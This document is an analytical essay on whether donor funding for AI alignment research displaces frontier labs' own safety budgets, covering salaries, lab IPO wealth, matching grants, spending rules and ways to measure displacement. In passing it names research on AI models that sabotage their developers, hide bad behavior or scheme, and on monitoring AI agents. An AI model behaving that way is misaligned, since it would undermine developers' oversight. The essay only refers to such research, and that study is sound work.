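About a tenth of MATS alumni have co-founded an organization. One of these organizations is Apollo Research, whose tests for scheming preceded OpenAI's own work on the problem. If Apollo did prompt that work, the donors who paid for the fellowship deserve some of the credit for OpenAI's spending on it. But labs could respond to bigger donor-funded programs by shrinking their own. Anthropic has little reason to train as many fellows if MATS trains enough good researchers for it to hire.

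### Pay inside and outside labs

Salaries outside the labs vary widely. UC Berkeley's *Assistant Research Scientist* (2026), an advertisement for a post at its AI safety center, listed a salary of $124,200 to $156,000. The MATS Residency, a salaried program for up to 30 independent researchers a year, pays $155,000 to $285,000, according to cleverhack. Resolution, the nonprofit with the $160 million grant, pays much more. The table gives the range from its September 2026 advertisement, *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*.

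| Level at Resolution | Salary | Typical hire |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $236,000 | Can reliably complete a well-defined project |
| 4 | $346,000 | Same description, more senior |
| 5 | $451,000 | Can lead a larger and vaguer area of work |
| 6 | $670,000 | Exceptional candidates |
| 7 | $930,000 | Exceptional candidates |

These salaries are for philosophers, although the job also suits people from other fields. Few philosophers have offers from labs, so it should be easier to add researchers here than in machine learning, and Resolution may be paying some philosophers more than it needs to.

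Lab pay is harder to compare because much of it comes as company shares. Resolution says it pays well above nonprofits and universities but won't match the labs' shares. If shares keep people at labs, higher outside salaries will attract researchers mainly from universities, public institutes and smaller nonprofits. The labs would lose few people, and one outside funder's money would displace work that another had paid for.

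### Where Resolution's staff came from

This is roughly how Resolution began. It launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent (Clark 2026, *Import AI 461*). Geoffrey Irving, who leads it, had been chief scientist at the UK institute, and two other founders came from the institute's alignment team. The remaining four came from Timaeus, a nonprofit co-founded by MATS alumni that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. So the launch left the total number of alignment researchers about the same.

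The move could still be worth paying for, because the same people may achieve more together. Resolution argues that different lines of theoretical research fill one another's gaps, and that groups that exchange ideas only every six months will have few chances to do so if superintelligence arrives in a few years. A larger organization can also spread the cost of good security over more projects.

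Labs do lose some people to outside groups. Irving led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before joining the British government, and cited the need for better coordination on AI as a reason in *Why I joined AISI*. *Coefficient Giving*, a page on the jobs site Simplify, includes a November 2026 notice from researchers who left Google DeepMind to start Sampura Research, an alignment nonprofit. The nonprofit's funder isn't clear from the notice. A departure like that causes ordinary crowding out if the lab closes the post, but adds a researcher to the field if the lab promotes someone junior instead.

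Resolution wants 40 to 80 staff within two years, about 7 to 13% of the field's 2025 headcount. It plans to hire experienced researchers and, for now, not people who need a lot of mentoring. It admits that this may worsen the shortage of people who can start new research groups and reduce opportunities for younger researchers. To partly offset these effects, it suggests working closely with groups that train people and passing some money on. The base grant includes a small budget for alignment research elsewhere and for shared services.

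The remaining $52 million depends partly on hiring, which protects Coefficient Giving from paying for posts that Resolution can't fill. But hiring someone from the UK institute presumably counts as much as hiring someone new to alignment, so the condition does little to expand the field. It may even encourage Resolution to offer higher salaries, since more hires could bring in more money. Resolution's announcement doesn't include a hiring target.

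### If compute does the research

Salaries for sixty people at level 5 would total about $27 million a year before benefits, so the $108 million base grant would cover them for about four years. Resolution also plans to spend heavily on compute, both for experiments and for AI systems that help with proofs and code, but it has ruled out large training runs.

Money spent on compute raises researchers' pay less, because alignment groups buy far too little to affect the world price of chips. Suppose half of the extra $30 million in the invented field above goes to compute. At an elasticity of 0.5, pay rises by 3.3% instead of 6.6%, and the labs lose about 10 researchers instead of 18. Romer considered a similar defense of research subsidies and wasn't persuaded, because equipment was only 5 to 7% of university research spending in the 1990s. Equipment could be a much larger share of alignment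 research spending now.

But automation could also make experienced researchers more expensive. Resolution says it still takes long experience and close mentoring to learn which theorems are worth proving and which experiments are worth running, and that AI systems don't yet judge this as well as the best researchers do. If one such researcher can direct a hundred AI agents, every employer will want to hire them, and could bid with the money saved on junior staff. Junior researchers would then have fewer chances to gain the experience that makes researchers valuable.

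Outside groups would also buy much of their compute from the labs. Resolution expects to use Codex and Claude Code, the coding tools of OpenAI and Anthropic, so part of a grant for automated alignment research would go to those labs. An outside group pays the listed price, which is usually more than the lab's own cost. As compute replaces people, a donated dollar could therefore buy less research than a lab's own dollar.

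Labs may not sell access to their best models. Resolution predicts that they will keep some from general release for long periods and refuse to share them with outside groups that have weak security. In that case, however much compute donors bought for outside researchers, the labs would still be doing automated alignment research with better models.

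## Is money from lab shareholders and staff outside money?

Much of the new money for alignment research outside the labs comes from lab shareholders. Under the definition used so far, a donation from an Anthropic founder is outside funding because it doesn't come out of Anthropic's budget. But the founder has a say in that budget and could ask the company to pay for the same research. Nobody appears to have measured whether such donations replace lab spending. The best evidence is ownership figures, some arithmetic and a few public statements.

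### The money as of December 2026

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. It sold shares at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Its seven co-founders say they plan to donate 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at that price. The pledges don't appear to be legally binding.

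Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund, and it matches shares that employees pledge to charity. About half of employees take part, according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*. Inquisitr, citing TechCrunch, puts the fund, staff pledges and matches at $156 billion. The founders' $112 billion must be on top of that, because the fund alone would be worth about $75 billion and the two together would exceed $156 billion. The total would be about $268 billion, or 18% of the company, close to the 20% that Anthropic says it will dedicate to the public good.

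OpenAI hasn't listed yet, but the nonprofit that controls it, the OpenAI Foundation, is already the largest US charity by assets. Its OpenAI shares, and its rights to more, were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It awarded only $41 million in grants that year. In March 2026 it pledged to give $1 billion over the next year, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). By December it had approved that much in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). At that pace, it would approve about 0.9% of its 2025 assets a year.

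It's unclear how much of the $1 billion is for alignment. Alignment would fall under a program the OpenAI Foundation calls AI resilience, which, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), also covers young users' safety and biological threats. The foundation's other programs are disease research and support for civil society, and in October it announced $50 million for 163 local nonprofits in *Supporting Communities* (2026). In September it announced that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, had joined its board, so alignment may get more attention.

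Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes. Stan (2026) notes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that this is a modeled projection that depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing. Only Anthropic has listed. The figure also looks high compared with the pledges. If Anthropic's $268 billion and the OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion were paid out at 5% a year, roughly the legal minimum for private foundations in the US, the total would be about $22 billion a year. The rest of the $40 billion would have to come from faster giving, higher share prices or other shareholders.

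But even a small part of it would change alignment funding. Two percent of $40 billion is $800 million, more than the upper estimate of philanthropic giving to AI safety and security in 2024. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) expects AI safety grants to pass $1 billion a year soon.

### One purse or two?

If a founder owns all of a small lab and wants $10 million of alignment research done, it makes no difference, apart from tax, whether the lab or the founder pays. If the founder gives $4 million to a university for work the lab was going to do, the lab can spend $6 million instead of $10 million. The crowd-out rate is 100%, as in the neutrality result, because the founder bears the full cost either way.

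No frontier lab has an owner like that. At the IPO price, the seven Anthropic founders' shares are worth about $140 billion, or 9.3% of the company. If Anthropic spent an extra $100 million on alignment research that earned nothing back, and its value fell by the same amount, the founders would lose $9.3 million, including $7.5 million they have promised to charity. Other shareholders would lose the remaining $90.7 million.

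The table shows the same calculation for other owners. A personal donation of $100 million would cost any of them the full $100 million, before tax.

| Who wants the research | Share of the lab | Their cost if the lab spends $100 million | Say over the lab's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole owner (invented) | 100% | $100 million | Complete |
| OpenAI Foundation | about 26% | $26 million | Its board controls the company |
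| Anthropic's founders together | about 9.3% | $9.3 million | 50.1% of ordinary votes |
| An employee with $15 million in Anthropic shares (invented) | 0.001% | $1,000 | Almost none |

So founders who want as much alignment research as possible should get the lab to pay for it, unless a dollar spent at the lab does less than about a tenth as much good as a donated one. They would save their donations for work the lab can't do well, and those donations would displace very little. Founders are therefore unlikely to deliberately move safety work out of the company's budget and pay for it themselves.

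Pressure from shareholders might still lead the founders to fund safety research themselves. Anthropic now has outside shareholders who didn't invest to support a charity, and it has told investors that the returns on its safety spending are unclear. If those shareholders objected to a project, the founders might drop it from the budget and fund a nonprofit to do it. Lab spending would then fall as donations rose, just as it would with crowding out. But the shareholders' objection would have caused the cut, and without the donation the research might not have happened at all.

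Anthropic's plans for its own fund are some evidence against the single-purse view. According to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*, the company says its safety and interpretability research stays in the business because it has commercial value as well as public benefits. The fund is meant for other things, such as payments to people who lose income because of AI. If Anthropic keeps to this, the fund won't replace its internal safety research. However, Anthropic will own the fund outright and hasn't published detailed governance rules for it, so it could change its plans.

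On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei also said that the company would need to direct its talent towards safety "even more so than it has already", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. A chief executive can easily say this, so Anthropic's figures on how it uses its compute would be a better test of whether it does, if it keeps publishing them.

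The OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI come closer to sharing one budget, because the foundation's board controls the lab and Bret Taylor chairs both. Displacement seems most likely in the grants OpenAI makes to outsiders. In 2024 the nonprofit paid for a $950,000 superalignment grant to the University of California, Berkeley, according to Observer, although the program had looked like one of the lab's own. If the foundation took over all such giving, OpenAI could cut its own grant budget to zero without any university noticing. The sums would be small, since OpenAI's known grant programs have been in the millions. The foundation would have a harder time replacing research inside the lab, which depends on unreleased models and staff who work with them every day.

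Ordinary employees can donate their own money, but they can't tell the lab to spend more. Their wealth may matter more for its effect on the lab's staff. Employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, according to Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*. A safety researcher who can now afford to leave might start a nonprofit, and the lab would lose someone who argued for a bigger safety budget. But managers may also listen more carefully to someone who can afford to quit.

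### Work that lab money can't buy

Some outside work is valuable mainly because the lab didn't pay for it, and a donation from the lab's owners may undermine that value. METR doesn't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, so it wouldn't take money that Anthropic's staff made from the company's listing if they gave it directly. Money that passes through a large foundation with many donors is harder to classify.

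A donor's bias could also be subtler than asking for a favorable report. Some people in AI safety expect donors with Anthropic shares to prefer technical research done alongside the labs to campaigns for a halt in AI development. This preference could be sincere, since people who joined a lab mostly believe that building AI carefully is a good idea. But they would also lose a lot of money if a campaign to stop the labs succeeded. Outside funding for such campaigns would displace little lab spending, but it is unlikely to come from lab wealth.

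Lab money and other money were never clearly separate. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt also invested. All three have funded AI safety research discussed earlier. To the extent that they kept their shares, these earlier donors depend on the labs too.

### Do other donors give less?

Money from lab shareholders and staff could also displace other outside money. A donor who cares only about how much alignment research gets done has less reason to give once Anthropic's founders have pledged $112 billion, and a finance minister can more easily argue for cutting a public program. If other donors gave 30 cents less for each new dollar, $1 billion from lab shareholders would increase total funding by $700 million, even if the labs' own budgets didn't change.

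No major funder appears to have said publicly that it is giving less to alignment for this reason. In the closest case, a writer who was setting up a donor advisory service argued in 2026 that individuals should stop donating to AI safety research and support lobbying instead, partly because research groups had plenty of money. Anyone who took this advice moved money out of research, though lobbying might have been a better use of it even without the listing.

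The big funders' spending suggests the opposite. Coefficient Giving's grants for technical AI safety rose from about $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025, and Coefficient Giving has since promised Resolution up to $160 million. The British government plans to give its institute another £120 million. But both might have increased their spending even more if they hadn't expected lab money.

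New donors can also allow grantees to accept more money from Good Ventures, since many don't want to depend on one funder. This probably works best while the new donors give relatively little. If lab shareholders came to provide most of a group's income, Good Ventures' grants would instead allow the group to accept more money from the shareholders.

A shortage of good projects could cause displacement even if nobody wanted to give less. Hazell estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants. Suppose they can find and check $600 million of good projects a year, and other donors would fund them all. If a lab employee funds one of these projects instead, another donor's money goes unspent, at least until grantmakers find more. Coefficient Giving's technical grants grew about as fast as the team making them, which suggests that hiring can ease the shortage.

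Some of this money may not be donated for some time. Leicht writes in *The Flood* that newly rich lab employees will find only a few political advocacy organizations to support, and may give them more than they can use well or hold off altogether. Research has more places to put money, but a donor without an adviser could easily hold off too. Unspent money doesn't directly displace other donors, though they may already have moved on because they expect it to arrive.

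### If lab valuations fall

The value of donations in lab shares rises and falls with the share price. In February 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, the founders' pledge was worth about $38 billion. At the listing it was worth $112 billion. The shares opened at $111.50 on the first day and closed at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). That fall reduced the value of the founders' pledge by about $19 billion, more than 25 times what philanthropists gave to AI safety and security in 2024.

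The OpenAI Foundation has the same exposure by design. In *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*, Taylor (2025) presented it as an advantage that the nonprofit's resources would grow with the company, but they would also shrink if the company lost value. OpenAI has cut the valuation it is seeking from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, according to Denar.mk's *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари*, a Macedonian summary of news agency reports. A 26% stake would be worth $39 billion less at the lower valuation. The foundation is still probably richer than it was in 2025, because OpenAI's value has risen so much since then.

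A fall would also hit the labs' own budgets. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year, according to the same reports, so it needs investors to keep funding it. Anthropic has more of a cushion, having raised $107 billion from its listing and a private share sale, but it has also committed about $900 billion to computing power and data centers, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. A lab that suddenly couldn't raise money would look for costs to cut, and alignment research that doesn't help sell anything would be an obvious one.

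The donors most worth keeping are those whose money has nothing to do with AI, because their giving is less likely to fall when lab valuations do. Suppose labs spend $300 million a year on alignment, their shareholders donate $200 million and everyone else gives $100 million. Lab valuations then halve, the labs cut their spending by a third and the shareholders give half as much. The total falls from $600 million to $400 million. If the other donors had already cut back to $40 million because labs and their shareholders seemed to be providing enough, the total would be only $340 million.

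In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from the founders of a cryptocurrency exchange, offered large sums for AI safety, and some people left their jobs to start new groups. The exchange collapsed that November, and the new groups had to compete for the grants that remained. Anthropic is a much sounder business than FTX was, with $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, so its donors are very unlikely to lose everything. But they could easily lose half. Anthropic's founders have sold only a small part of their stock so far, just over 23 million shares in the listing, worth about $1.9 billion, according to WGCU.

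One argument for keeping the shares anyway is that they should be worth most if AI advances quickly, when alignment research is most urgent. If the shares fell because progress had stalled, donors would have less money but researchers would have more time. The argument fails if an accident causes the fall, because a serious one could wipe out the money just as people realized how much they needed it. The July break-in at Hugging Face wasn't bad enough to do that, since OpenAI was still seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion afterwards.

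## How can a funder limit displacement, and how could it be measured?

A funder can't see what a lab would have spent without outside funding. But it can try to limit displacement by choosing which research to pay for and attaching conditions to its grants, and a government can also regulate the labs. Nobody appears to have tested these methods on AI labs, so the evidence comes from economic models and from studies of charities and American schools.

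### Choosing topics that labs neglect

The simplest precaution is to fund research that labs weren't going to do. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) shows how a large funder chooses topics. Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million over five months on technical safety research, in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. It listed 21 research areas, marked eight as favorites and warned that it would hold proposals in three others to a high bar.

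In its guide to research areas, Open Philanthropy (2025) sets a high bar for three of them: AI models designed to be easier to understand, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. It thought the first two were more appealing than tractable and that the third had failed to make clear progress. It also doubted that its own staff could tell useful proposals in these areas from useless ones. None of its reasons was that labs already do such work.

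Labs have little commercial reason to pay for most of this work, so the high bar applied to research where displacement is probably lowest. The favored research includes searching for inputs that make a model misbehave and testing whether a model that tried to sabotage its developers would get caught, both of which labs have good reasons to do themselves. The ranking could still be right, since a successful project that displaces lab spending equal to half its cost does more good than one that displaces nothing and fails.

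In at least two places, Open Philanthropy considered what developers would do anyway. It wanted research on models that reason in readable text to go further "than commercial researchers are already incentivized to do". It also preferred studies of deliberate misbehavior to studies of blunders, because it expected developers to fix blunders as their models became more capable.

Funders can also consult experts, but expert rankings may steer them toward the topics labs care about most. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 researchers to rate areas of AI reliability and security research from 1 to 5 on importance and on how much progress $10 million over two years would bring. The survey covered 105 areas, and each area's score is the product of its two average ratings. Tests of whether a model can help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons scored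 about 20 out of 25 (4.67 × 4.33). Six of the ten highest-scoring areas involved better tests for dangerous abilities, which labs need for their own release decisions.

A funder could multiply each area's score by the share of a grant that it expects not to displace lab spending. If the expected displacement is 70%, a score of 20 falls to 6, behind an area whose score of 12 falls to 10.8 with 10% displacement. The scores are rough, since four of the top five areas had only three or four raters, and the displacement figure would be a guess. Reading what labs publish would improve the guess. In 2024 Delaney, Guest and Williams sorted 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI into nine approaches, and looked for approaches that the companies had little reason to take up.

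A topic that labs neglect when a grant is made may not stay neglected until the project ends. Open Philanthropy expected a typical project to run for six months to two years, and labs' interest in monitoring AI agents grew in less time than that after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Funding neglected topics can also encourage labs to neglect them, because a lab loses less by dropping a topic if it knows that foundations will pay for whatever it drops.

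### Matching

A lab that receives free research can cut its own spending and be no worse off. Under a matching grant, the lab gets outside money only if it also spends its own.

In the earlier worked example, a lab with a budget of 1,000 spends 60 on safety. If outsiders give a flat grant of 60 for the same kind of research, the lab cuts its own spending to 3.6, so the total is 63.6. If they instead match the lab's spending one for one, the lab still spends 60 and the total is 120. The match makes safety research cheaper, which encourages the lab to buy more, but the lab also needs less of its own money to get the same amount. In this formula the two effects cancel out. If a lab wants exactly 20 units of safety, a match adds nothing to the total, because the lab and the funder each pay 10 and the total stays at 20.

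Whether a match works also depends on where the funder's money would otherwise go. Andreoni and Bergstrom (1996), in *Do government subsidies increase the private supply of public goods?*, compare models of a government that refunds a fraction *β* of every gift to a public good. In one model, the government collects whatever taxes it needs to pay the refunds, and each giver owes a fixed share *s* of the cost. If the others' gifts stay the same, raising the total by a dollar costs a giver

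1 − *β*(1 − *s*)

If a contributor gets a 50% refund and pays 10% of the taxes that fund it, giving a dollar costs them 55 cents. Andreoni and Bergstrom prove that a higher refund always raises total spending on the public good, as long as people want more of both the public good and private goods when they have more to spend.

In another model, the government fixes everyone's taxes in advance, uses the money to pay the refunds, and spends the rest directly on the public good. Someone who gives an extra dollar gets *β* back, but the government has *β* less to spend. Total spending on the good therefore rises by 1 − *β*, which is what the gift cost the giver. An extra dollar of the public good still costs the giver a dollar, so the refund changes nothing unless someone's tax exceeds what they would have given voluntarily.

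A foundation that has set aside $60 million for alignment, and will spend it whatever happens, is like the government with fixed taxes. When a lab gives $1 million to a matched project, the foundation moves $1 million to it from other alignment research. Total funding rises by $1 million, just as it would have without the match. If the lab in the worked example understands this and values all the research equally, it spends $3.6 million, the same as with a flat grant of $60 million.

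A matching grant limits displacement only if the funder would otherwise keep the money or spend it on something else, such as malaria nets. That is an awkward commitment for a funder that cares about alignment, because it must withhold money from good research whenever a lab refuses to pay.

Coefficient Giving's matches, described earlier, are meant to diversify its grantees' donors, not to raise lab spending. Coefficient Giving invites people who give at least $250,000 a year to AI safety to ask about matching opportunities, but it doesn't say what happens to unclaimed matching money.

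Some evidence suggests that matches can attract new money in charity. Meer studied DonorsChoose.org, a website where teachers ask the public to pay for classroom projects. Matches increased giving to the requests that qualified and didn't appear to reduce giving to similar ones. This may not apply to labs, because a lab negotiating with a foundation, unlike a member of the public choosing a classroom project, can find out what the foundation would otherwise do with the money.

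Funders can also require recipients to raise matching money. Andreoni and Payne suggest requiring charities to match part of a government grant with increases in private donations. In alignment, research groups would then turn to the labs for money, which could make them less independent. METR couldn't do this without giving up its policy on lab payments. Hagen (2024), in *Strategic interaction in the market for charitable donations*, finds that a matching grant's effect depends on whether the lump-sum grant paid alongside it is larger or smaller than the charity's fixed costs.

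### Rules against cutting back

Andreoni and Payne also suggest requiring a charity's total spending to rise by the full amount of its grant. In their data, charities lost donations mainly because they cut their own fundraising, so many could comply by fundraising as much as before. A university group with an alignment grant doesn't control any lab's budget, so the rule would have to apply to the lab itself.

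Federal education funding in the United States has come with such rules for decades. Under Title I, the federal program for schools with many poor children, a district generally has to keep its state and local spending at 90% or more of the previous year's. Another rule requires federal money to add to other funding rather than replace it. In special education, states must maintain their full financial support from year to year unless they get a waiver.

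The government can enforce rules like these when the accounts are clear. After Texas cut its support for special education by about $33 million in 2012, the US Department of Education moved to withhold the same amount from a later grant, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2018.

But a district can obey the rules and still use federal money to replace its own. The economist Nora Gordon found in 2004 that increases in Title I money at first left state and local funding unchanged, but that within three years local governments had cut back substantially in response. A rule based on last year's spending can't stop a district from raising its budget by less than it would have without the federal money.

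That weakness would be much worse at a lab. Suppose a lab spends 60 of its R&D budget of 1,000 on safety, and the budget grows to 3,000 the next year. A 90% rule would require it to spend only 54 on safety, or 1.8% of the new budget. To keep up its effort in any useful sense, the lab would have to maintain the 6% share and spend 180.

It also isn't clear who could impose the rule, since a lab could refuse a foundation's terms. Governments can offer more, including contracts and cheap access to public computing. A joint fund such as the Alignment Project could ask its corporate backers to certify that their internal alignment share hadn't fallen. That would at least provide some information about the labs that agreed, although a lab planning a cut could decline.

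### A minimum safety share

Governments could pass laws setting the share of AI research budgets that labs must spend on safety. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a May 2024 article in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and many co-authors urged big technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets toward safety and ethical use.

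No government appears to have adopted the proposal. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't specify how much they must spend. As far as outsiders can tell, the labs haven't come close voluntarily either. The 6% of R&D compute that Anthropic reported for its sample week in July 2026 is less than a fifth of the proposed share, though compute and budgets aren't quite the same thing.

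The audits and fines discussed earlier influence what a lab chooses to spend, but a minimum share removes part of that choice, regardless of what outsiders fund. If half of Anthropic's compute bill went to R&D, a minimum share of one third of that half would have come to about $1.5 billion in the first six months of 2026, compared with the earlier estimate of $270 million.

A lab would have good reason to meet the requirement with whatever qualifying work it values most, such as monitoring its own AI agents, which it needs to do anyway, or making its chatbot more reliable for customers. Strict definitions like Westover and Sheffield's would help, but displacement could continue within the quota. If a foundation pays for research into what happens inside models, a lab could drop its own research on the subject and do more monitoring instead. Its safety share wouldn't change, but the funder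 would still have displaced the kind of research it wanted.

Labs that multiplied their safety spending by five or six would also need more researchers, and would probably hire many away from universities and nonprofits, including researchers whom foundations fund. A careful lab might decide that the legal minimum is enough and spend no more.

### The figures that labs would have to publish

To measure displacement properly, researchers would need the same figures from every lab every year, based on a single definition of safety. The table lists the main figures.

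| Yearly figure from each lab | Mistake it would prevent |
|---|---|
| Safety share of R&D spending, by research area | Missing a cut in one area because another area grew |
| Number of safety researchers and their average pay | Counting raises as extra research |
| Compute used for safety, apart from salaries | Reading a switch from people to AI agents as a cut |
| Gifts to outside researchers, apart from internal work | Counting a donation as growth in the lab's own team |
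| Budget planned before a large grant round | Missing a cut because the whole company was growing |

A lab's planned budget is the most useful figure because it comes closest to showing what the lab would otherwise have spent, but it is also the figure a lab would least want its rivals to see. An independent auditor could collect the plans in confidence and publish only the total difference between planned and actual spending across labs.

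The areas could come from O'Brien and colleagues, who group their 105 areas into 20 categories, about as many as an accountant could handle. The list covers only technical work on or around a model, so it leaves out research on laws and institutions. It would also have to stay nearly the same for years to allow comparisons, even though the field keeps changing.

### Comparing funded and unfunded areas

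Without these figures, researchers can still study what labs do in public. They could compare the labs' output in areas funded by a large grant round with their output in areas it didn't fund.

1. Collect the labs' safety papers, and perhaps their job advertisements, for several years before and after the grants.
2. Have people who don't know which areas received grants sort them by research area.
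3. Compare the growth in funded areas with the growth in unfunded ones.

Suppose labs published 40 papers a year in the areas a funder later supported and 40 in the areas it didn't. After the grants, they published 50 a year in the funded areas and 60 in the others. If the funded areas would otherwise have grown like the rest, the grants led labs to publish 10 fewer papers a year. If the grants produced 30 papers a year, they displaced one lab paper for every three they produced.

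That assumption is weak because funders don't choose areas at random. If labs were already leaving the funded areas and would have published only 50 papers there without the grants, the grants displaced nothing, but the comparison shows a loss of 10. If labs were instead rushing into those areas and would have published 80, the grants displaced 30 papers, but the comparison still shows a loss of only 10.

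Open Philanthropy's 2025 round probably has the second problem. The areas Open Philanthropy favored build on work that labs had recently published, including Anthropic's research on models with hidden bad behavior and OpenAI's method of training models to reason about their safety rules. A comparison would therefore tend to understate displacement and might even show crowding in. Andreoni and Payne found the same bias in their study of charities. In their simplest estimate, grants seemed to attract donations, and the 76-cent loss appeared only when they used their political instruments.

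Alignment researchers could look for an instrument of their own. Open Philanthropy said its list favored areas its grant evaluators knew well. If some areas made the list only because of an evaluator's background, their funding would have little to do with labs' plans. But grantmakers probably learn much of what they know about the field from the same papers that excite people at labs, so the instrument might still be correlated with those plans.

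Another way around the problem is to compare applicants who won grants with those who narrowly missed out. The National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* describes a study by Andreoni, Payne and Sarah Smith of more than 5,000 applications to Britain's lottery fund between 2002 and 2005, all reviewed by a panel of citizens. The study compared successful and unsuccessful applicants and found that, overall, the grants didn't displace the charities' other income.

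A researcher could measure displacement at labs by comparing funded topics with unfunded ones. The Alignment Project funded 60 of its 101 shortlisted applications, so a researcher could check whether labs did less work on those 60 subjects than on the other 41. The test would be better if a funder chose at random among proposals of nearly equal quality. The funder would lose little, and the choice wouldn't depend on its judgment about where labs were heading. Open Philanthropy called its 2025 round "partly an experiment", but that experiment was meant to show how much demand there was for funding.

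Even if grants were assigned at random, labs could distort the results by moving researchers from funded areas to unfunded ones. Output would fall in one group and rise in the other, so the comparison would count the move twice, even though the lab's total safety spending hadn't changed. A company-wide event could distort the results just as much. The July 2026 break-in gave labs new reasons to study monitoring and control, one of the areas Open Philanthropy had favored a year earlier.

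Papers are also a poor measure of spending. A lab may stop publishing on a topic because it has become commercially valuable or dangerous to discuss, even as the lab spends more on it. Job advertisements reveal some of this unpublished work, but not the part done by AI agents.

The $40 million round may have been too small for this design to detect displacement. On the earlier rough estimates, it equaled about 4 to 7% of a year of Anthropic's safety compute, and Anthropic is only one lab. Even if every dollar had displaced a dollar of lab spending, the effect would be almost impossible to see when spread across several labs and 21 areas. The method is more likely to work in a narrow field where outside grants pay for a large part of the work.

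### China as a comparison

China looks like a natural test, because its independent AI safety groups have almost no philanthropic money. If outside funding leads labs to spend less on safety, Chinese labs should, other things being equal, put a larger share of their budgets into it than American labs do.

The shortage of money for AI safety in China is partly due to law. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, China has 539 billionaires, and one or two of them could pay for a sizable safety field. But a 2016 law puts charity under the leadership of the Communist Party, which steers donors toward approved causes such as education and health. Another 2016 law requires foreign nonprofits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, under the supervision of the public security authorities. ChinaTalk estimates that Western philanthropy for AI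 safety totals $250 million to $600 million a year.

The Chinese state does less to fill the gap than you might expect from its institutions. The China AI Safety and Development Association launched in February 2025 as the country's counterpart to the British and American institutes (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), but according to ChinaTalk it has no budget or staff of its own and connects people who already work elsewhere.

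The comparison requires knowing what Chinese labs spend on safety, and none of them appears to have published a figure. Their public statements describe activities instead. DeepSeek, for example, says that it tests its models for safety throughout development, according to Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*. Outside tests are also weak evidence of spending. *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, in the state-run Global Times, reports that a Chinese safety company found DeepSeek's version 4.1 much safer than its predecessors, but DeepSeek could have achieved that with a large safety team or by applying other people's published methods at little cost.

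Even with good figures, many other differences could explain a gap between the countries. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) reports that American export controls limit the compute available to Chinese developers, and that private investment in AI is smaller in China than in the US. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), Chinese labs have adapted to the shortage, but their engineers spend time making models run on domestic chips. A lab that is short of chips and engineers may do less safety research whoever else is funding it. Government rules work in the opposite direction, because China, according to Mint, requires many safeguards that American companies adopt voluntarily.

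Outside funding is also hard to distinguish from lab spending. The government-backed Shanghai AI Lab develops its own models and accounts for about one in ten papers in a database of Chinese frontier safety research. Its safety budget could reasonably count as either lab spending or public funding, and the choice would change the estimate of displacement.

The biggest obstacle to measuring displacement by comparing Chinese and American labs is that Western philanthropy also reaches Chinese labs. They can read the same papers as American labs and use free tools such as the UK institute's Inspect. If published research lets labs cut their own spending, it could do so in both countries, and the comparison might then show no effect.

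Researchers would learn more from a sudden funding change inside China than from comparing China with the US. ChinaTalk reports that, in the years after the law on foreign nonprofits, many Chinese groups went from raising 80 to 90% of their money abroad to raising 80 to 90% of it at home. But that change came before Chinese labs had alignment budgets that it could have affected. If China opened its safety groups to private donors, a researcher could compare Chinese labs' alignment spending before and after, provided that the labs were already publishing their figures.
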